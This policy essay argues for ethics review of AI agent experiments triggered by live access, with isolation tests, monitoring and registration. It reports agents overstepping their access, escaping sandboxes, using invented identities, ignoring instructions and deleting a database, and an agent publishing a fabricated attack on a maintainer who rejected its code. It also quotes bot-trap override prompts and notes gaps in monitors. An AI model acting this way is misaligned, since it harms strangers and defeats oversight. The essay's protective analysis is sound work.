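Code execution with an open network connection can give an agent almost every other kind of access. Mythos 5 needed an account on PyPI to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a telephone number to get the email address. Anthropic reports that the model could not find a free telephone service and tried several ways to get money for one. When those failed, it found an email provider that did not require a number, then opened the account and published the package. A list of its tools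 at the start would not have included email or publishing.

Reviewers should therefore give code execution with an open connection the same scores as open internet access, even if the planned task is only to analyse data. An agent that controls an ordinary browser should also get these scores, unless something restricts which sites it can reach and what it can submit. Waghmare and Sufi are similarly cautious, treating any tool unknown to their system as irreversible.

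A sandbox with no outside connection would score much lower, but the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that researchers can be wrong about whether their sandbox has one. A reviewer should therefore base the score on a test of the sandbox, preferably one in which a capable model tries to get out.

### Grades that expire

A grade can also become outdated while the access stays the same. AI Village and AISI both found that newer models could do more with the same access. Liu and colleagues advise companies to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change. For an experiment, this would mean a new grade with each new model.

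Regrading access for each new model could be a lot of work for a project like AI Village, which often adds models. But some grades depend less on the model than others. If the mail server only lets an agent email 20 approved recipients, that limits a stronger model almost as well as a weaker one, provided that the agent cannot access the server's settings or send mail another way. A grade that is low only because the current model cannot find addresses, or usually follows instructions, should expire when the model changes.

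New models will not always need higher scores, since some behaved better than older ones in Anthropic's simulated tests. A team that wants a lower score for a better-behaved model would need evidence from its own setup. Pallikala and Hariprasad's method of scoring logs could help, since it covers whether an agent recognises irreversible actions and tells third parties that it is an AI. They plan to try it first in sandboxes with invented data and no outside contacts, so a team could gather its evidence in a trial run without putting third parties at risk.

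## What review triggered by access would catch, miss and cost

Grading an experiment's access only helps if somebody sends the experiment to a reviewer. The access trigger would do this for every experiment that gives an agent live access. Nobody appears to have published it as a complete proposal. The closest are Sharkey and colleagues' call to audit every expansion of a system's affordances, and Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's call for outside review of any research that could harm people. The argument for the trigger has four steps:

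1. An agent with live access can harm third parties.
2. Existing ethics review often does not cover those people.
3. Researchers know what access they have granted before they start, and others can easily check it.
4. Researchers who grant live access should therefore get the experiment reviewed before it starts.

### Objections to the argument

An agent's task is a poor guide to whether the agent will cause harm. Most live access, such as looking up train times, harms nobody, and a critic could reasonably want review only when there is some sign of danger, such as a task that involves persuading strangers. But in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), researchers gave agents simple, harmless tasks and introduced faults into their tools and network connections. Without the faults, the agents did almost no measurable harm. With them, they often misbehaved, sometimes with real-world consequences, although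 no prompt was malicious. Broken pages and failed connections are routine on the real internet, so a harmless task is weak evidence that an agent will do no harm.

A critic might also prefer to broaden the definition of a human subject to cover anyone an agent could foreseeably contact, so that review boards would see these projects without a new rule. That would help at universities, but it would still leave out organisations such as Heifer International and most privately funded projects. It would also rely on researchers to recognise that their agents might contact someone. *AgentFugue* (2026), a study of groups of agents working together on long tasks, told its conference that it involved no human subjects, so IRB review "does not apply". That may well be right, but AI Village's organisers could have written the same in good faith.

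The claim that researchers know what access they have granted is the weakest of the four. Anthropic and its contractor did not know that their agents were online, and OpenAI did not know that its agents could get online. Still, a team can test in advance what access its agents have, but it cannot test whether a board will regard Apple's reviewers as human subjects.

Even if the first three steps hold, review may not prevent the harm. The Zurich researchers had their Reddit experiment reviewed and then went against the committee's advice, which was not binding. Nobody has measured whether prior review makes agent experiments safer, and the evidence that it does is indirect. In several recorded cases, nobody outside the team had asked an obvious question, such as why an agent that needed to download tools could also write to programmers. Review can help only if the reviewer has the power to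 refuse an experiment and reviews it again when the model changes.

One reason for a rule specific to AI agents is that a reviewer can't read an agent's actions in advance, but could have read Encore's code or the flawed Linux patches. Still, Encore and the patches exposed strangers to harm without any agent, which is a good reason to review other experiments on live systems too, as IEEE S&P's rule does after the fact.

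### The recorded cases under an access trigger

The table assumes that teams would have declared their access honestly.

| Experiment | What the team would have declared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Email accounts and an internet connection | Review |
| Kapoor and colleagues' iPhone app | Accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub | Review |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Email and a command line, used with volunteers | Brief review |
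| AISI's July 2026 test | Open internet access | Review |
| Zurich's Reddit experiment | AI-written comments on a public forum | Review, which the project had already had |
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | No working browser | Missed, unless the rule counts actions a person carries out for the model |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | No internet access | Missed |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | No direct internet connection | Missed |

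The trigger works well when researchers grant access on purpose. It would have sent AI Village to a reviewer before the agents wrote any emails, though the reviewer would also have needed to see each new goal. The GPT-4 case calls for a small addition to the rule, which should also count a model as having live access when the experiment's design has a person carry out its instructions on real websites. Whether the model or a person operates the website makes no difference that matters to the worker who answers.

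Review triggered by access would miss the most serious cases. All the break-ins at real companies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reported from their 2026 tests came from access nobody had meant to grant. The Australian law firm Sibenco points out that Meta's incident, like Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's, happened in an environment run by Irregular.

### Whether testing the isolation closes the gap

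A stricter rule would require a team that declares no live access to prove it. The team could first try to reach outside addresses from within the sandbox, which takes minutes and should reveal a connection somebody left open. It could then have a capable model try to break out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says outside testers must verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. Before a run, they should also have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

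This would probably have caught the access that Irregular left open. Anthropic also searched transcripts of its own recent internal evaluations and found several similar misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems, and the search found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary.

A test for escape is less conclusive. Suppose a model escapes in one of every 1,000 runs. A team that tries 50 runs has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing an escape (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), so it learns little from seeing none. Over 1,000 real runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 percent. A model told to escape should succeed more often than one busy with another task, so the test is more sensitive than these figures suggest. But OpenAI's agents got out through one vulnerability by May and a different one in July, so fixing what a test finds does not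 make the next run safe.

Removing a sandbox's outside connections is more reliable than testing them. Anthropic's practices allow only one, to the interface through which the model runs. That rule would have excluded the package service that OpenAI's agents used to escape. Teams would have to install all the software an agent might need beforehand, which is tedious but feasible for many tests.

Together, these checks would catch nearly all access left open by mistake and more of the access that agents obtain themselves. They would also extend the rule to many more projects, since every sandboxed agent experiment would need a check. Most teams could keep the results on file, and a reviewer would need to see them only if the check failed or the team had switched off the model's safeguards.

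### Rules adopted since the July incidents

AISI now requires staff to justify giving its agents internet access. In its incident report, it also says that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and should limit in advance how far it could get.

Anthropic's practices start from the same default and add a condition. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. A reviewer should check both whether the agent needs the access, as AISI's rule requires, and whether people could stop the agent, as Anthropic's practices require, because a team may have a good reason to grant access that it cannot control.

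Under the practices, every prompt should also set out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Testers should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor that knows the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic says it had previously relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

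In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

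None of these rules would have applied to AI Village. The Australian guidance is for cybersecurity testing, and Anthropic's practices bind only partners who run cyber evaluations on models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says they do not apply to customers who use ordinary safeguarded models, as nearly all academic experiments with agents do.

Anthropic's approach suggests a way to enforce an access trigger outside universities. A developer can withhold an unreleased model from a tester who won't accept the developer's conditions, whether or not the tester has dealt with an IRB. Developers would still be judging their own access decisions. Governments have so far been more hesitant. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry develop shared practices that might later become formal standards, but is not seeking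 to mandate requirements for leading developers.

### The EU's conditions for real-world testing

The closest thing to an access trigger in law is Article 60 of the EU's AI Act. It governs tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. High-risk systems include many that companies use to hire people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. A company may test such a system before releasing it only if it meets conditions that include the following:

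- The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, has approved the test and a written plan covering its aims, methods, scope and monitoring.
- The company has registered the test in an EU database.
- The people taking part have given informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Suitably qualified people oversee the test.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of up to six more.
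- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can treat the test as approved, unless national law rules this out. The deadline protects companies from a slow regulator, but it also means an overworked authority may approve a test without reading the plan. An approved test must still go through any ethics review that EU or national law requires.

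Under these rules, a company testing an agent like Luna on real job applicants in the EU would have to tell the applicants first. Some of the conditions would be harder to apply to agents that write to strangers. An email cannot be unsent, so a strict reading of the last condition might rule out such agents.

Most agent experiments would fall outside Article 60, however, because an agent that sends thank-you notes or builds an app is not a high-risk system. The Act can still cover real-world tests of systems that are not high-risk, but it does not appear to require anyone to approve them.

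The consent rule also leaves out some of those a test can affect. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates in" the test, so a programmer whom an agent unexpectedly contacts may not count, and a charity cannot count because it is not a person. Article 60 does more for outsiders by making the company liable under EU and national law for any damage the test causes, whoever suffers it.

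The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended these tests in July to more products, such as medical devices, and lets member states allow them for others, such as cars. Its stated aim was to foster innovation, but it kept prior approval, so legislators evidently thought prior approval was compatible with making testing easier.

### What review would cost

Delay would hurt safety testers more than most researchers. AISI tries to find a model's dangers before the public can use it, so if the developer keeps to its release date, each week spent on review is a week lost from testing. AISI's pause after the July incident lasted about two months, and Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for up to a month. Those pauses show how much time can be lost when controls are added in a hurry, which may be more than reviewing them beforehand would take.

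Review could also make tests less realistic. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a debate over whether to connect some test environments to the internet, after technology firms had kept such environments isolated for a generation. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, argues that testers can measure a model's abilities only under conditions close to the threat they are studying. This is a good argument for allowing controlled access, but not for exempting it from review. A more serious worry is that researchers would run a worse experiment in a sandbox to avoid the paperwork.

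Small teams may give agents live access because they cannot afford to simulate the internet. *Agent Meltdowns* reports that its team could not afford to host a full copy of the internet and did not want to fill real sites such as GitHub and LinkedIn with invented profiles. A rule that made live access expensive would therefore burden a university group more than a company that can build its own simulated web.

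Review triggered by access would cover many studies of web browsing, though it is hard to say how many. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) reported to its conference that it tested web agents on established benchmarks without involving human subjects, but not whether the agents used live websites. *WEBSERV* (2025) reported more usefully that its agents used copies of websites hosted by the researchers and did not interact with live ones at scale. One question about live access on the submission form would separate studies that use live websites from those that don't.

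The volume of reviews would be manageable only if most projects got very little attention. If one in 20 of NeurIPS's 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025 had given an agent a live browser, there would have been about 1,080 projects to review. Two reviewers spending two hours each on every project would need about 4,300 hours. If researchers instead filled in a short record that one person checked in 15 minutes, the checks would take about 270 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that routine browsing should need only a short record, without committee review.

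Boards would also need people who understand agents. The reviewers of *Agent Meltdowns* prompted the researchers to check all the agents' outgoing connections, which an ethics board might not have thought to request. The researchers found that the agents had mostly visited GitHub, Bing and Archive.org and had not contacted third parties without authorisation. But they made this check after the agents had finished, too late to prevent any unauthorised contact. If somebody had asked beforehand, the team could have blocked every site the agents did not need.

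### Registration, standing approval and monitoring

Critics who accept the problem but not the cost could choose something lighter than prior review.

**Registration** would require researchers to record a live experiment without waiting for permission. The AI Act offers a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists what companies must register for a real-world test, including a unique identification number and the company's name and contact details. With a similar register for agents, somebody who received a strange email could look up who had sent it, provided that the agent gave its number. Mythos 5 probably would not have given one when using its invented identities. Registration would also show how many experiments are under way. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about and that the scale of the problem is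 unclear.

With **standing approval**, a committee would approve a common setup once, such as a browser that blocks the final request before it reaches a website, and any team could then use it. This would save the most time on routine work. Like a grade, a standing approval could become outdated, so it should name the models it covers.

**Monitoring with a duty to report** would let experiments start at once and rely on people to stop them. OpenAI plans to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes to worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models, Claims Journal reports. An alert that fast would have cut short the activity of AISI's agent, which lasted a day and a half. It would have come too late for some of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package within about an hour, and far too late to stop an email. Anthropic's new monitor blocks suspicious actions before they happen, but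 it looks for attempts to escape or get online, so a polite message sent through an approved account might not set it off.

A duty to report depends on somebody noticing the incident, and one of Anthropic's went undetected from January to August. Companies' duty under Article 60 also covers only serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A bulk download of customers' data might qualify, but 300 false emails to charities probably would not.

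| Measure | Access granted on purpose | Access left open by mistake | Access an agent obtains itself | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of declared access | Reviewer can refuse or limit it | Missed | Missed | Days to weeks |
| Isolation test | Not relevant | Usually found | Sometimes found | Hours to days |
| Registration | On record | Missed | Missed | Minutes |
| Standing approval | Checked once for each setup | Missed | Missed | None after the first approval |
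| Monitoring that can block actions | Some harm prevented | Some harm prevented | Some harm prevented | Time to set up |

Only prior review has someone outside the team ask whether the experiment needs to involve strangers. An isolation test and a monitor would have done more against the break-ins of 2026, and neither needs a committee. For an experiment in a sandbox, a team could run both and keep the results. Once the agent can write to people, publish or spend money, these checks cannot settle whether it should, and someone who does not need the experiment's findings is better placed to decide.

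## Commercial agents with the same access and no review

Anyone can connect an agent to an email account, a browser and a payment card without asking permission. Researchers could therefore object that requiring ethics review for this access burdens a small and fairly careful group while protecting few of the people agents bother. A false email is no less harmful to a charity when a company sends it, so it seems unfair to require only universities to get approval first.

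This parity objection could support reviewing everybody or reviewing nobody, since either would be equal treatment. Its claims about access and harm are largely true, as cases outside of research show. The dispute is over whether researchers owe strangers more than other people who run agents do.

### Who the Common Rule leaves out

The Common Rule applies mostly to federally funded research. HHS's *Lesson 1*, a training course for research staff, explains that no comprehensive set of regulations protects the subjects of other studies. Medicine is a partial exception because the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, so a company that tests a new drug at its own expense may still have to follow the agency's rules.

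Officials have considered widening the Common Rule several times. President Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments favoured it on moral grounds, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014). The prevailing view was that a rule for all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially as most of the added studies would carry little risk. Meyer (2020), in *There Oughta Be a Law*, traces two later attempts. In 2011 HHS suggested that institutions with some federal funding for research on people should apply the rule to all their studies. In 2015 it proposed covering some privately funded clinical trials, but the final rule in the Federal Register dropped that too.

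State laws can go further than the Common Rule, which leaves them in force. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* describes a professor who argued that, under state law, internet companies could not do research on their users without a review board's approval. The professor wrote to Facebook, the dating site OkCupid and Maryland's attorney general, but does not appear to have forced either company to seek approval.

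Many organisations accept ethics review that the law does not require. Meyer reports that between 74 and 90 percent of institutions historically ticked the box that extended the Common Rule to all their research. The genetic testing company 23andMe sent much of its research to an independent board, and Microsoft and Fitbit did so for some of theirs. Meyer also cites Apple's App Store rules, which require approval from an independent ethics board for apps that conduct health research on people. A private company can therefore require ethics review from other companies that need something from it.

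### Checks on private agents

Private use of agents grew quickly in early 2026. OpenClaw, the framework used in the App Store experiment and *Agents of Chaos*, gained millions of installations within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Within a week, its users had directed more than a million agents to Moltbook, a discussion site for agents. These figures may be inflated, because researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity. Nobody appears to have counted how many private agents write to strangers.

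United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) explains that OpenClaw made agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a friend of the writer who planned to give an agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit "as an experiment". If real-world access triggered ethics review, a university group that did the same would have to go through it.

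Private agents do face some checks. Developers test their models before release, and their terms of service can forbid spam and harassment. Milli Chronicle's *Reports of deceptive behaviour in advanced digital systems surge* quotes Google on its layers of safeguards and outside evaluations, and OpenAI on systems designed to halt before higher-risk actions. But developers cannot examine every account and instruction that customers later give a model. Product liability law mainly compensates people for injury or damaged property, so it offers little to someone who receives an insulting message. The laws on automated calls and bot disclosure also apply to companies, with the gaps already described.

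The same article reports on a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The study found nearly 700 cases from October 2025 to March 2026 in which AI systems ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or misled people, and the number rose fivefold over the period. The centre drew on users' public posts, so the rise could partly reflect more users and more interest in such stories.

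*Pandora's Bots*, a warning from the law firm Akerman to its clients, describes four commercial or private failures in which the operators mostly harmed themselves. One coding agent deleted a company's live database after being told 11 times not to change anything. An engineer gave another agent $50,000 in cryptocurrency, and the agent gave most of it to a stranger who told it about a sick relative. Operators have good reason to prevent losses like these, but much less reason to prevent an agent from annoying strangers when they lose nothing by it. Akerman advises clients to have a person approve any action that is irreversible or affects third parties. A reviewer might impose much the same condition on researchers, but companies are free to ignore the advice.

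### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human contributor who understands each change. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom".

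Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh could not find out who was running it and asked the operator to get in touch.

The operator came forward anonymously six days later and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the account Shambaugh quotes in a follow-up post, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs and blog about its work, and had usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file included the description "scientific programming God"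 and an instruction not to let people intimidate it. Shambaugh thinks the agent probably wrote part of the file itself.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted alone, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a person had written the post. Outsiders cannot check which is true, because the operator is anonymous and has not published full logs. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so any developer enforcing its terms of service would have seen only part of what the agent did.

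The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that these comments appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. People who first read Shambaugh's account or the original exchange were less likely to side with the agent.

A rule requiring ethics review when researchers give agents real-world access would not have covered this operator. The project closely resembled AI Village, with a broad goal, public accounts and little supervision, and neither had an ethics review. The main difference for the people affected was that Rob Pike and Simon Willison could find out who ran the Village, and its director answered and changed the agents' instructions, while Shambaugh had nobody to complain to for nearly a week.

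Volunteers can also set their own rules. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the policies of six open-source projects and found that only matplotlib and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, explicitly covered agents acting alone. The other four made "the contributor" responsible, so maintainers have nobody to hold responsible when an agent's operator is hidden. The incident prompted a proposal to amend the rules of SymPy, a mathematics library, but its maintainers had not adopted it by May. Matplotlib's rule gave Shambaugh clear grounds to reject the code, but it could not prevent the agent's retaliation.

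### Two emails to Bruce Schneier

On 2 September 2026, the security writer Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first was from an agent called Tenner. Its operator had given it a server, a digital wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to increase that to $10. It was not allowed to use the operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

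Tenner reported that over twenty hours, CAPTCHAs, limits on new accounts and suspicion of its server's address had stopped it, but identity checks never had. It said it had set up its own mail server without a domain name, bank card or telephone, and that six of its seven outgoing messages got through. Its account, if accurate, supports Willison's doubt about simply removing an agent's email account.

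The second agent described its survey of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. It contacted 497 servers, received replies from 477 and found that 257 asked new members an application question. Eight of these included an instruction meant to catch bots, such as telling a bot to ignore the question and add 24 and 24. The agent withheld the name of one server whose trap was invisible to people, because naming it would have made the trap useless.

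This was in effect a small internet measurement study, run by software for an unknown operator. A university team might have asked a review board about it first, and the board would probably have said that it involved no human subjects. Schneier accepted in a reply to a reader that a person might have been pretending to be an autonomous agent, though both emails read like AI writing.

Neither email seems to have done any harm, but both show how hard it is to separate research from other uses. Tenner's task had a budget, a time limit and written rules, much like an open-world evaluation. It may have been a study, a hobby or an advertisement, and Schneier had no way to tell which. Another reader mentioned a video in which the mathematician Hannah Fry had an agent run a mug business. The agent, threatened with closure if it made no sales, sent unsolicited emails to about 200 recipients, for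 whom it made little difference whether the purpose was science, business or entertainment.

### Whether researchers owe strangers more

One argument for treating researchers more strictly is that they expose people to risk for the sake of knowledge. A salesperson offers something the recipient might want, whereas someone who gets a test email may gain nothing. But AI Village's agents offered charities a free tool, and many sales emails are worthless to everyone but the sender.

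Companies also seek knowledge. Meyer's *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018) uses the term "learning activities" for the many ways companies study people, only some of which meet the traditional definition of research. A company that sends two versions of an agent's email to see which gets more replies is learning from strangers just as a researcher would. The company may never publish the results, in which case the public puts up with the nuisance and gains no knowledge from it.

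A better argument is that some researchers switch off protections that ordinary customers cannot remove. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI tested agents without the filters against cyberattacks, and those agents did the most serious damage on record in this field. These tests need outside review even if nobody reviews the agent that answers a company's customers. This argument does not cover AI Village or the iPhone app, whose organisers used commercially available models.

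Researchers also choose tasks and conditions because they might cause failures. *Agents of Chaos* deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice, while a business normally wants its agent to work. The contrast is weaker for private individuals. For example, the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun hardly supervised it, even though its personality file encouraged conflict. Carelessness differs from looking for failures, but the people affected could be equally unprepared for either.

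The Common Rule's scope depends largely on funding. The government can attach conditions to its grants because it can withdraw the money, but it has no such hold over a hobbyist. That explains why researchers face review and others do not, but it does not show that research is more dangerous or that review is pointless. Universities already have review committees and staff, so protecting strangers costs less there than elsewhere. As Narayanan and Zevenbergen argued about Encore and advertisers, other people's lower standards are a poor reason for researchers to lower theirs.

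### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The parity objection had a public test in 2014, when Facebook and researchers from Cornell University published a study. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had shown nearly 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts than usual and measured the mood of what they wrote. The effect was tiny, but many users were furious when they read about the study.

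Facebook constantly adjusts what its users see, and an ordinary change to its software would have needed no consent either. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, the paper's editor explained that the academics' review board had exempted their part of the work because they were analysing existing data. The company's own ethical standards were not available, and it did not have to follow the Common Rule. Schroeder (2016) saw a loophole, since a federally funded institution can avoid oversight by working with a private company, a practice that one of the Maryland campaign's letters called "IRB laundering".

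Agent experiments could follow the same pattern. A university team could let a company run the agents, then study the logs as existing data. AI Village already offers its transcripts to researchers, and an academic who uses them would probably need no review of the emails the agents sent. A rule that covers only researchers should therefore also apply when they help design a run or ask a partner to carry it out. Otherwise, the strictest universities would have the most reason to find a less careful partner.

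It is less clear why people objected to the Facebook study. Collins's *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes the summary of a 2019 paper by Meyer and colleagues, who ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of introducing either of two untested policies for everyone, but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better. If people dislike experiments as such, the demand to review researchers but not companies may rest partly on prejudice.

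Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think the result came from comparing averages. Suppose 30 percent of people cannot eat a dairy dessert and a different 30 percent cannot eat one with peanuts. An experiment that serves both will be unacceptable to 60 percent, even if none of them objects to experiments. They reanalysed seven of the paper's nine scenarios, estimating how each person would have rated both policies. The experiments scored 3.48 on average, against 3.44 for each person's least-liked policy, so the aversion disappeared. They attributed the results in the other two scenarios to wording that revealed something objectionable only when describing the experiment.

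*Critical Condition* reports six studies in which people judged a corporate experiment by its least acceptable policy. When they accepted every policy, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. On this view, Facebook's users objected to the company manipulating what they saw, and would have objected even if it had not been running a study.

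Meyer's group had people rate all the options side by side and still found experiment aversion. Mazar and colleagues later concluded that the effect was neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's group had exactly reproduced the original effect when it repeated the original study, and had failed to find it only in six studies that changed the scenarios.

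All these studies asked people to rate descriptions, and none involved AI agents. Still, both sides' results suggest that the label "research" is a poor basis for regulation. Meyer and colleagues may be right that the label makes people more suspicious than the facts justify, or their critics may be right that people care about what is done to them, whatever it is called. Rob Pike's anger fits the critics' account better, because he was objecting to an unwanted email from a machine, which a company could also have sent.

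### Three remedies

A regulator who accepted the parity objection could review every operator, review none, or require all of them to identify themselves and honour opt-outs. The table shows how each remedy might have affected three of the recorded cases.

| Remedy | Village's email to Pike | Attack on Shambaugh | Cyber tests with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review researchers and private operators | A reviewer could have limited outreach | No effect unless the operator had applied | A reviewer could have asked for containment and monitoring |
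| Review neither | No change | No change | Only the tester's own rules |
| Same identification and opt-out duties for all | Little change, as the email already linked to the project | An operator who complied could have stopped the agent sooner | Little effect, since an agent that breaks in gives no notice |

Reviewing every agent would take a huge amount of work. At 15 minutes each, checking a million agents would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full-time for a year. Operators often change their agents' tools and instructions, so many checks would soon be out of date. Anonymous operators would be the least likely to apply. A rule covering only companies whose agents write to thousands of strangers would be more practical, because these companies are easier to find and have more to lose.

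Reviewing nobody would treat people equally and cost nothing, but it would not make strangers any safer. It would also remove outside scrutiny from tests run with safeguards turned off, where the case for review is strongest.

Identification and opt-out duties suit private operators best because they depend on what an agent does, so nobody has to decide whether Tenner's task was research. They also take little enough work to apply to millions of agents. Websites, email providers and model developers could require a named operator as a condition of service, as Apple requires ethics approval for health research. These duties would not prevent the first unwanted message, so researchers who write to strangers should also need a reviewer. A researcher who uses an ordinary agent to book a train ticket should need only the short record proposed for low-risk access, because the parity objection is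 right in that case.

Honest operators also need a reason to comply. Tenner complained that it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, yet websites blocked it just as they blocked bots that didn't disclose this. Websites are entitled to refuse agents, but if they treat labelled and unlabelled ones alike, operators who hide their use of AI will get further than those who follow the rules.
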